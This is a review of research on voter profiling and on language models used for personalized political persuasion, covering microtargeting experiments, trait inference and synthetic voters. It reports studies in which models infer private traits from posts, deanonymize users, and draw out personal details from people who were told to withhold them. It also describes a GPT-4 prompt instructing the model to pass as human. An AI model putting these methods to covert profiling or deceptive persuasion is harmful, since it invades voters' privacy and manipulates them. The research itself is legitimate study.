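# Language models as tools for voter profiling and personalized political persuasion

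## Voter profiling, targeted messages and where language models come in

Voter profiling means recording or inferring facts about individual voters, such as their age, party, concerns and likelihood of voting, to help a campaign decide whom to contact and what to say. Microtargeting means using such data, about individuals or small groups, to choose who receives a political message or what it says. Campaigns did both for years before language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became widely available in late 2022. These models lowered campaigns' costs for reading and writing text. A campaign with a few facts about each of a million voters can now generate a different message for each one and use software to answer replies.

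Public debate tends to merge the question of whether AI-written messages persuade people with the question of whether tailoring those messages to the individual makes them more persuasive. The two are separate because an AI-written message could work well even if tailoring added nothing. To answer either question, it helps to know what campaigns already knew about voters and how much they could influence them without AI.

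### What a campaign knows about a voter

In the United States, voter profiling starts with the voter file, a database of registered voters that combines their contact details and voting history with data campaigns have bought or collected. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes what campaigns find in these files and how they use it; Nickerson had directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. The files are built on official lists, which are public records that state election offices keep to check eligibility and stop people voting twice. The official list gives a person's date of birth, gender, address and often a phone number, as well as which elections they voted in and whether they voted in person or by another method. Because the ballot is secret, it does not show whom they voted for, and much of profiling is an attempt to infer this.

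Campaigns add to the voter file partly with public data. A home address links the voter to census averages for the neighborhood, such as income and education, and to past results in the precinct. Consumer data companies sell more information, and what campaigns most want from them is a working phone number. The number on an official list can be 20 years out of date, and a volunteer reaches 10 to 15 people an hour by phone, compared with two to four by knocking on doors. Estimates of education and home ownership are cheap, while data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases cost more and cover few people. Nickerson and Rogers found that the vast majority of these consumer variables don't improve predictions once the analyst knows how the person behaved before. For example, knowing someone's income does little to help predict whether they will vote if the file already shows that they voted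 last time.

The most useful information comes from voters themselves, who donate, volunteer, sign petitions and answer questions at the door. Someone who opens a campaign's emails about taxes twice as often as its other emails has revealed an interest without stating it. The pattern is similar outside the United States. Bennett's *Brief to the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* lists the doorstep, phone calls, petitions, outside suppliers and social media among the possible sources of voter data for Canada's federal parties. Those parties operate largely outside national privacy law, as do the registered parties in Australia that *The Political Exemption* (Cohen, 2021) examines.

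Analysts turn this material into scores. A behavior score is the estimated probability that a person will do something, usually vote or donate. A support score, typically from 0 to 100, estimates how likely a person is to favor a candidate, so about 70 of every 100 people with a score of 70 should favor that candidate. A score of 50 means that the analyst cannot tell which side the person is on, though the person may well have firm views. A responsiveness score, which campaigns also call a persuasion score, estimates how someone will react to being contacted.

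Analytics companies build the scores by surveying a sample of voters and extrapolating from their answers. *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, describes firms that send thousands of surveys a week to people on the voter file, asking whether they will vote and for whom. For the persuasion score, the firms also run an experiment within the survey to test whether hearing a candidate's position on an issue changes people's support. They merge the answers with the voter file, train a statistical model on the combined data and use it to score everyone who wasn't surveyed. Campaigns buy the scores by subscription.

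Persuadability is the hardest of these to predict. A campaign can check a turnout score against the official record after the election, but it can't observe how the same person would have answered both with and without a message, so it has to estimate the difference from groups. Analysts can also find many false patterns. Nickerson and Rogers give the example of an analyst finding that people aged 37 to 43 lean Republican more than those slightly younger or older, which is more likely to be chance in one sample than true of the whole country.

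### Cambridge Analytica

The political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made this trade famous in 2018, when news broke of how it had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Its approach grew out of academic research. By 2013, researchers could predict a range of personal traits from people's "likes" of public Facebook pages, and could tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that Cambridge Analytica and its chief executive, Alexander Nix, learned in late 2013 or early 2014 of work at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre that used Facebook profiles to predict five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

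To build profiles, the firm then worked with Aleksandr Kogan, who had developed a Facebook app that asked users personality questions and collected their likes and their friends' likes. The legal blog Byte Back reports in *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) that 250,000 to 270,000 people used the app, and that the firm obtained data on another 50 to 65 million through them. According to the FTC, an algorithm trained on this information generated personality scores. The data was later used to profile and target US voters.

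In December 2019 the FTC ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception. The firm had not filed an opposition by the deadline, according to the FTC's opinion, and Nix and Kogan had already accepted settlements that required them to destroy the information. Facebook separately agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty for violating an earlier privacy order. These rulings addressed how companies handled personal data and did not determine whether anyone voted differently as a result.

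Nobody has shown that the firm's messages changed anyone's vote. The firm had promised clients that it could read voters' personalities and match messages to them, but later revelations suggested that it lacked these abilities, as Bernard (2024) notes in *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI*. Even a perfect personality score would have been only a first step toward persuading a voter. To show an effect on votes, someone would have had to withhold the messages from a comparable set of voters and compare the two groups, and no such comparison is public.

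Comparisons made after the fact are a weak substitute. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a 2026 study of other ads from the 2016 campaign, matched data on who saw messages discouraging voting with official turnout records. After adjustment for 35 characteristics, turnout was 65.89% among people who saw the ads and 67.75% among people who did not. The ads may have caused the difference, or advertisers may have targeted people who were already losing interest in voting, in ways the 35 characteristics don't capture.

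### How to measure what tailoring adds

Random assignment removes that second explanation. Chance decides who receives a message and who goes into a control group, which receives nothing or something irrelevant. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in every respect, even those nobody measured, so a later difference between them is an effect of the message. Researchers can do this in a questionnaire with recruited participants (a survey experiment) or where people encounter the message in ordinary life (a field experiment). Chance still leaves some difference between any two groups, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

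Researchers state the size of a message's effect in percentage points or standard deviations. If support for a policy is 40% in the control group and 44% among people who read a message, the effect is 4 percentage points, not 4%, because 44 is 10% more than 40. When people answer on a scale, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. If attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, a message that moves the average by 5 points has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Readers can compare that figure with results from a study that used a different scale, such as a seven-point one.

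The gain from personalization is the effect of a tailored message minus the effect of a generic one, written without information about the recipient, on comparable people. In a hypothetical example, a campaign seeking votes for a bus tax randomly divides 3,000 people into three equal groups. The control group reads nothing, and 40% of them support the tax. The second group reads a good generic message, and 46% support it. Each person in the third group reads a message tailored to their age, job and party, and 46% of that group support it. The tailored message raised support by 6 points, which is a lot for a political message, but the generic message raised it just as much, so the gain from personalization is zero. A consultant who showed the client only the control group and the tailored group could wrongly credit the personal data with all 6 points.

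Gains are also harder to detect than effects. If the tailored group had come out at 48%, the apparent gain would have been 2 points, but with a thousand people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is more than 4 points. The campaign would need about 10,000 people per group to detect a true gain of 2 points reliably, so a small study may find no gain even when there is one.

The choice of comparison also matters. Some researchers compare a message that fits the reader with one that deliberately does not, but a badly fitting message may do worse than a generic one. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) included both comparisons by giving some participants a message tailored to their real traits, others one tailored to false traits, and others one with no tailoring. Only the comparison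 with the untailored message measures the gain from personalization as defined here.

### Persuasion before language models

The baseline for persuasion in US general elections is low. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own, run with a door-to-door canvassing organization. In the existing studies, mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in the last two months before an election changed candidate choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one vote per 800 people contacted, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval. The new experiments, which tested face-to-face conversations far more precisely than earlier work, found an average effect of zero.

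Timing and party labels account for much of this. Contacting voters more than two months before the election moved them by about 2 points when researchers measured the effect immediately, though that estimate is uncertain, and the effect had disappeared by later surveys. The average effect was 3.23 points on ballot measures, where voters decide on a policy and see no party name beside the options. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a general election campaign, most voters have heard the arguments and can follow their party, so another message adds little.

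*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) does report an exception, which involves targeting. Early in the 2016 race, the researchers' partner organization ran experiments to learn which groups of voters responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on those groups. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Choosing the right recipients can therefore help, but it took large experiments to find them. A purchased list of traits would not have identified them, and in some elections the organization found nobody to target with this method.

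The best evidence on television-style advertising comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020). It reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which 34,000 people watched either real campaign ads or, as a control, a car insurance ad. The campaign ads moved opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. They moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

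Coppock and colleagues' more important result for microtargeting is that the effects of ads varied little between people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to similar degrees, as did people inside and outside battleground states. Profiling could help a campaign if a small average effect hid large effects on some viewers and none on others, but it is of little use if everyone reacts to an ad in about the same way.

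In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments that campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad moved vote choice by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and by 2.3 points in lower-profile races in 2018, and some ads were more persuasive than others by a small but politically useful margin. These effects are larger than those Kalla and Broockman found, partly because survey respondents see the whole ad and answer right away. Even so, the differences between ads suggest that a campaign can gain something just by testing its ads and showing everyone the best one.

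Tailoring has to beat that strategy, and Tappin and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could. *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes the design. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people watched either no ad or one of many video ads about a US immigration bill or a universal basic income. The researchers used their answers to train a model to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had done best overall, or one chosen at random; a control group again saw none.

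The targeted ads were about 70% more persuasive than the single best ad. This is the strongest result in favor of microtargeting from before chatbots, but the whole advantage came from targeting by one trait, such as party. Adding age, ideology or moral values did not increase it. The advantage also differed a good deal between the two policies. The 70% is relative, so if the best single ad moves opinion by 3 points, targeting would bring that to about 5.

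In a further experiment, the researchers tried a different kind of tailoring and chose the issue itself to suit each person. Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting peril or fizzer* quotes their finding of "no evidence" that this beat showing everyone one good, pretested ad. This tailoring did beat sending out untested ads.

Harukawa (2021) found a larger effect with a similar two-stage design and five real ads attacking Joe Biden. Among voters with no party allegiance, targeted ads lowered the intention to vote for Biden by 7.1 points more than randomly chosen ones. But that group had only 586 people, and targeting had no significant effect among partisans. The study also compared targeted ads with random ones, which are easier to beat than the best of the five.

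### From a voter's record to a conversation

A microtargeted campaign collects data, infers what is missing, chooses recipients, writes and delivers the message, and learns from the response. Language models can help with every step, but with some more than others.

Language models are good at organizing untidy data. A canvasser's note might read "worried abt rent, son in army, not evenings". Older software could store that note but do little with it. A language model can turn thousands of such notes, emails and call transcripts into database entries like "housing costs", "military family" and "call before six". This matters more than another purchased list would, because the information voters volunteer is the most valuable kind.

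Cambridge Analytica needed millions of Facebook profiles and a purpose-built algorithm to infer voters' traits. A general-purpose language model can guess traits from ordinary text without special training, though its accuracy is a separate question. Language models have changed less about how campaigns choose whom to target. Conventional statistical models can easily predict future voting from past voting. Persuadability is harder to score because it has to be estimated from experiments, which generated text cannot replace.

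Language models make the largest difference in writing the messages. Tappin and colleagues could only choose among existing ads, and a campaign whose staff had time to write only five versions of a leaflet could only choose among those five. A language model can write a new version for each voter in the file. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) showed in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that an off-the-shelf model could automate the matching of ads to personality, though they call the effects rather small. The earlier finding that one trait was enough gives some reason to doubt that thousands of versions will do much better than a few. It doesn't settle the question, because a text written for one reader can use details about that reader that finished videos can't include.

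Campaigns used to either send a fixed message to many people or hold a live conversation with one. A language model can hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once and answer each person's objections as they come up. Conversation alone doesn't guarantee success. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers talked to voters face to face, and close to a general election their average effect on voters was still zero. But those canvassers worked from a script, and a model can draw on far more facts and arguments than a volunteer can remember.

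Replies then go back into the voter profile. A model can sort them by topic and tone, flag people who seem to be wavering and suggest what to send next. But the campaign still lacks a reliable sign that the message worked. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that online advertisers can keep improving their targeting because they learn whether a customer bought the product, whereas campaigns struggle to get reliable information about attitudes and votes. A voter who replies that a message convinced them may have been going to vote that way all along.

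## Inferring a voter's traits and opinions with a language model

Language models can help fill the gaps in a voter profile in two ways. A model can use what people write to guess traits they have not stated, which researchers call attribute inference. It can also take a profile and answer questions as a person with those traits might. Such a simulated respondent is called a synthetic voter.

Predicting a group's survey answers, predicting one person's party or income, and predicting which argument will change that person's mind are different tasks. Language models are fairly good at guessing some traits of individuals and the average answers of some groups, but there is little evidence that they can predict what will persuade a particular person.

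### Guessing traits from what people write

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models can infer personal traits from online comments. It gave nine models 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and had them guess up to eight traits of each author, including location, age, income and occupation. Slight clues could be enough. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and OpenAI's GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

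GPT-4, the most accurate of the nine models, got 85.5% of the traits right with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Its accuracy was 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. The researchers estimated that it needed a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers would. Removing place names with a commercial tool gave only partial protection, as GPT-4 still identified about 55% of locations.

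However, the researchers didn't ask the Reddit users whether any of this was true. They read the profiles, recorded what they believed about each person and scored the models against those judgments. They also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal facts, and dropped the labels they were unsure of. The 85.5% figure therefore applies to people whose posts reveal their traits to a careful reader, and most voters haven't written posts like that.

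A later study, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), tested guesses against the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had displayed beside their usernames, after removing comments that stated either directly. With the method of Staab and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 92.1% of these traits right, with an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age. The paper's own method scored lower, at 84.6%, but traced each guess to particular posts, typically about 3% of what the person had written.

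Most of these traits are of little use to a US campaign. The official voter list already includes sex, location and age, and income adds little to it. The information campaigns most lack is whom a person supports, and neither study tested whether a model could infer that.

### Guessing party

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. Their data came from 3,511 Debate.org members who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum. They measured accuracy with F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. On this task, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

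When GPT-4o inferred a person's party from a single text, it scored only 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Combining its most confident guesses about each person raised the scores to 0.75 on Debate.org and 0.83 on Reddit for political posts, and to 0.69 and 0.80 for posts on other subjects. Arguments about religion revealed a person's party almost as well as arguments about politics did, while sports, music and fashion revealed less. The model's least confident guesses were close to chance and its most confident ones scored above 0.8, so a campaign could keep the confident guesses and leave the other entries blank.

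These scores are good, but the task was easy because everyone in the sample was a declared or obvious partisan. A campaign's hardest cases are independents and people who rarely discuss politics. The accuracy is also not clearly better than the 85% that researchers had reached with Facebook likes by 2013, though the two measures differ and GPT-4o needed only a prompt.

A campaign can use a guess about a Reddit user only if it can connect the username to a registered voter, and models can help with that. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that models with web access could predict people's demographics "with reasonable accuracy" from a username alone, though they may rely on gender and political biases when an account has few posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that a model searching the web could identify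 people from online profiles stripped of links and account names. Those profiles still included institutions, interests and the names of people the users knew.

Campaigns don't need to do this when voters write to them directly. A chatbot could also prompt voters to reveal clues about themselves. Staab and colleagues simulated this with a GPT-4 chatbot that tried to learn a user's location, age and sex. A second model played the user and was instructed not to reveal any of them. The chatbot guessed right 59.2% of the time. Some providers' usage policies and European data protection law restrict political profiling, but in 2023 the models rarely refused requests to infer traits. Google's refused 10.7% of them, and the others refused fewer.

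### How to build a synthetic voter

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a model from 2020. They turned each respondent's record from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into a short first-person description with details such as race, gender, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They then added an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for and recorded the probability the model gave to each candidate's name. If one name had more than half the probability, they counted it as the synthetic voter's choice.

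These choices matched the real respondents' reported votes in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. But the description included the person's party, and many Americans nearly always vote for their party's candidate. Among strong partisans, the match was 97% in all three years. Among pure independents, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

GPT-3's estimates of total support also varied in accuracy. It put Mitt Romney's 2012 support at 39.1%, close to the survey's 40.4%, but put Donald Trump's 2020 support at 47.2% when the survey had 41.2%. An error that large could get the winner of most competitive races wrong. Argyle and colleagues proposed synthetic samples as a cheap way to try out questions before paying for a survey of real people, and one of their three studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3. They did not claim that the model could simulate a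 specific individual.

### What later tests found wrong

Synthetic voters' answers tend to vary less than real people's, a finding that *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls "variance collapse." Synthetic voters can also combine opinions in ways that real people do not. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) gave six models 100 questions from the 2024 election survey and compared each real person's full set of answers with the closest synthetic set. For the people who were hardest to match, the closest synthetic set was 28% to 37% further from their answers than the closest set from another real person.

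Kumagae and Kaneko got a smaller gap, 25%, with a crude method that drew each answer at random from the real group's totals and ignored how opinions go together. That method used the real answers, which a campaign simulating voters would not have. Stronger language models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap somewhat, but no language model in any setting matched a simple statistical model that also accounted for how pairs of answers were related.

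Stereotyping is the more serious problem for targeting. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers on US social attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A campaign that used the models to choose which group of voters to approach on an issue would have chosen the wrong one in half of the US cases. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. However, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) cites earlier work in which models showed too little difference between groups.

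Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the US questions, no model did better than tie with the table. A campaign with a decent poll can make such a table in a spreadsheet.

Giving the model far more information about each person improves its predictions only slightly. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built simulations of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the people and their "twins" in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Simulations that used only 14 demographic facts, including party, scored 0.746. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for simulations using demographics alone,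 where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers calculated that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as asking ten people.

An earlier project reported much better results from simulations built on two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is the best evidence that simulating individuals can work, but campaigns can rarely interview a voter for two hours.

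### Simulated voters in the 2026 campaign

Republican campaigns were using synthetic voters by April 2026, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). One product, Aaru, creates a pool of simulated voters for an area, polls them about candidates and predicts how they will respond to an ad. Another, MiroFish, uses polls and news stories to forecast how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. Republican users told Axios that Aaru reproduces a local electorate well and is much faster and cheaper than polling. The story includes no comparison with real polls or election results to support the claim about accuracy.

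Others were warier of simulating voters. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab who helped write guidelines for parties on simulated focus groups. Novelli accepts simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming, but not for making decisions such as whether to enter an alliance, or for learning how voters make sense of politics. One reason is that models reproduce average people better than unusual ones, and unusual people can shift the opinions of those around them. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters*, an article in a campaign trade magazine, Greenwood (2026) likewise allows that simulations may make some useful predictions but insists that they are fundamentally different from people.

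### Predicting what will change someone's mind

Testing an ad on synthetic voters is more demanding than polling them, because the model must correctly predict how the answers of people who saw the ad differ from those of people who did not. A model that gets poll answers roughly right can still get this difference badly wrong.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show this with an experiment on 11 climate messages and exercises, which had 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small commercial models simulated each participant. Their predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as accurate as simple regressions trained on human data, which were off by about 23. But their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Much of that error came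 from predicting what people would do, which the models did less accurately than predicting attitudes. Even so, campaign ads move vote choice by only a point or two, so an error several times that size would hide the differences between ads.

When Li and Ji gave the models examples from similar respondents, the simulated answers became more accurate, but most of the effect estimates became worse. So even if a consultant's synthetic voters reproduce last month's poll, that does not show that they can be used to pick the best ad.

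Predictions about individuals look weaker still. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings and then been able to revise their own. The 12 models received each person's demographics and personality scores. Their rating changes were only weakly related to those of the real people, and 11 of the 12 conformed to other participants' ratings more than people did. A campaign that relied on them would overestimate how easily voters change their opinions. All 12 were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so stronger commercial models might do better.

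A chatbot can persuade someone without predicting what would work on that person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that ordinary persuasion experiments don't show whether a model succeeded by working out what the listener believed or by using rhetoric that works on most people.

### What 80% accuracy means for a target list

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 voters, of whom 20% are persuadable, and a classifier that is right 80% of the time about both the persuadable and the rest. That is generous, since GPT-4o only just reached such scores on the easier task of telling committed Republicans from committed Democrats. The classifier would sort the voters like this:

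| | Persuadable | Not persuadable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as persuadable | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 6,400 | 6,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Only half of the people on the target list are persuadable. The classifier mislabels a fifth of each group, but the unpersuadable group is four times as large, so it wrongly flags as many people as it correctly flags. If only 5% of voters were persuadable, the same classifier would flag 2,300 people and be right about 400 of them, or 17%.

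The list is still useful because half the voters on it are persuadable, compared with a fifth of all voters, and it includes 80% of all persuadable voters. At 12 phone conversations an hour, volunteers would need about 270 hours to speak to everyone on the list, compared with more than 800 hours to speak to every voter. The time saved matters less when software sends the messages and each extra contact costs very little.

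Any given person on the campaign's list has no better than an even chance of being open to persuasion. If the campaign also guesses each person's main concern, and is right 80% of the time whether or not the person is persuadable, only 1,280 of its 3,200 individually written messages will reach a persuadable voter and address the right concern.

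## GPT-4 given a person's details: written messages and debates in 2024 and 2025

A campaign can benefit from unreliable voter profiles if messages based on them persuade people better than one message sent to everybody. In 2024 and 2025, five research teams published experiments in which they gave OpenAI's models facts about real people, or descriptions of their personalities, and measured how people responded to what the models wrote. Two teams found that tailored political messages did no better than generic ones. Two found that people rated messages that fit their personality or values as more persuasive. The fifth found that GPT-4 argued more effectively when it was given six facts about its opponent.

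All five teams used GPT-4 or its predecessors, which OpenAI released in 2023 or earlier and which are now several generations old. Newer models may tailor messages better, but they may also write better generic ones, so the gain from personalization could have grown or shrunk since.

### Ten facts and a 200-word message

Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports the largest of these tests, with 8,587 Americans and GPT-4 as it stood in July 2023. Participants first gave ten details about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. The researchers chose these partly because campaigns can find them in voter databases.

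A web application then inserted one, three, five, seven or nine of the answers into a prompt for GPT-4. The prompt called for an argument of about 200 words that would persuade "person X" to accept a position on a political issue. GPT-4 was to let the personal details guide its arguments, tone and style without mentioning those details, and to pass as human. Participants read the message and answered five questions about the issue.

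About 64% of participants got a message tailored to their own details. Another 16% got a generic message, which GPT-4 wrote from a nearly identical prompt without personal data. For 10%, the application supplied incorrect details, so the message might have been written for someone of a different age, religion and occupation. The remaining 10%, the control group, read nothing. The table gives the rise in support for each position over the control group, in percentage points.

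| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

GPT-4 was clearly persuasive on three of the four issues. The fourth was renewable energy, where support was already so high that it had little room to rise. Generic messages shifted opinion by an average of 6.20 points, which is large compared with the effect of campaign ads, though opinions on policies are easier to change than opinions on candidates.

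The tailored messages scored 1.37 points lower than the generic ones (4.83 against 6.20). This shortfall could be chance, since the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the difference (tailored minus generic). But a true gain of 2 or 3 points from personalization would be hard to square with these results. On China and NATO, the tailored messages did worse than the generic ones by more than chance easily explains. They scored higher only on privacy, by a margin that could be chance, and the messages with wrong profiles scored just as high on that issue, so the personal details can't have been what helped.

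The wrong-profile group also shows how a weak comparison can make tailoring look more effective than it is. On NATO, messages with the right profile beat those with the wrong one by 4.66 points, but the generic message beat both. Across the four issues, wrong-profile messages had only half the effect of generic ones. A campaign that infers traits instead of asking for them will send some wrong-profile messages.

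Each extra detail in the prompt added an estimated 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and messages based on one detail did about as well as messages based on nine. No single detail, including party, worked better than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4's information about what particular groups believe may have been wrong, so that it tailored its messages badly. Or it may have had a group's average view right but written as if every member held it, which could make a message stereotyped or off-putting. The last two explanations fit the errors that researchers have found in synthetic voters. A better model might fix those errors, but it would not help if the first explanation is right.

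The University of Oxford (2024) quoted Margetts as saying that the result went some way towards challenging the "grand claims" of technology executives about microtargeting with models like GPT. The paper is more cautious. Its authors tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected that later work might find gains from microtargeting, especially in conversations.

### Matching a message to a personality

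In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested the kind of personality matching that Cambridge Analytica had promised its clients. They focused on openness to experience, the trait that distinguishes people who seek novelty from those who prefer the familiar.

Researchers took ten political ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and had a language model score how well each should appeal to people high in openness. In two studies, 440 and 804 participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and filled in a questionnaire about their openness. For each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and ad, the rating fell by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other.

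Next, the researchers had GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT model GPT-3.5 rewrite ads in two versions, for people high and low in openness. About 800 people rated each model's ads. The effect of a mismatch was 0.01 for GPT-3, which could be chance, and 0.03 for GPT-3.5, which probably was not. Automation worked, but both effects were less than half the size of the original ads' effect, which was already small.

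Simchon and colleagues calculate that a typical improvement in fit would leave 2,490 more people in every 100,000 "persuaded", meaning that their rating of the ad would cross the midpoint of the scale. They never asked whether participants' opinions had changed. They defend using ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which means that one measure accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other.

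In a later study by the same group, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), some participants saw a pop-up warning them about targeting alongside personality-matched political ads. The matched ads kept an advantage despite the warning.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven smaller experiments with 1,788 people in total. Many of the messages advertised phones or sneakers. The political ones were short speeches for climate action, and ChatGPT tailored each speech to one of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. In one experiment, 192 people read all five speeches and divided 100 points among them according to how persuasive they found each one. People who cared more about fairness gave more points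 to the fairness speech, with points rising by 0.25 standard deviations for each standard deviation of concern. The figure was 0.22 for authority and 0.17 for loyalty, and there was no clear effect for care or purity.

Matz and colleagues also measured how much people would donate to politicians. In an experiment with 196 people, participants who were one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more, out of a possible $100, to politicians whose speeches used liberal themes rather than conservative ones. In a stricter version, each of 320 people saw only one speech, about either fairness or loyalty. Participants still rated a speech as more persuasive when it suited their politics, but the effect on what they would donate was small enough to be due to chance.

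None of these climate experiments included a generic speech. Only the last of the seven experiments compared tailored messages with generic ones, using ads for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike sneakers with 297 people. The tailored Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and raised the price people said they would pay by $117. For the sneakers, any gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Matz and colleagues therefore found evidence that personalization improved a holiday ad, but for political messages they showed only that people prefer a speech that fits them to one written for somebody else.

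In a letter to the journal that had published the Oxford experiment, Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages enough, and that ten "simple sociodemographics" were a poor substitute for psychological traits. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) accepts the first point. In the experiment's own data, participants noticed the tailoring only slightly. They were 4.3 points more likely to say that a tailored message would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. The reply also agrees that the result did not prove that AI cannot personalize.

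Hackenburg and Margetts rejected the second point. They replied that party, race and age have a large influence on political attitudes, and that campaigns can get this information. That is a strong answer for elections, because a US voter file does not contain a personality score, so a campaign would have to infer one and accept the errors. They also noted that they had measured changes in attitudes, which several of the studies their critics relied on had not.

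### The same arguments for everyone

A second team compared tailored messages with a generic one and again found little difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two survey experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on political topics in schools with 1,819. Participants answered three questions about the issue, and GPT-4 then argued against their position. People who leaned neither way also got a persuasive message.

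The researchers compared four approaches. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to about a dozen facts about the reader, including age, religion, income, occupation, city, party and ideology. A third exchanged six rounds of messages with GPT-4, which argued its case directly. The fourth also had six rounds, but with a model that used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

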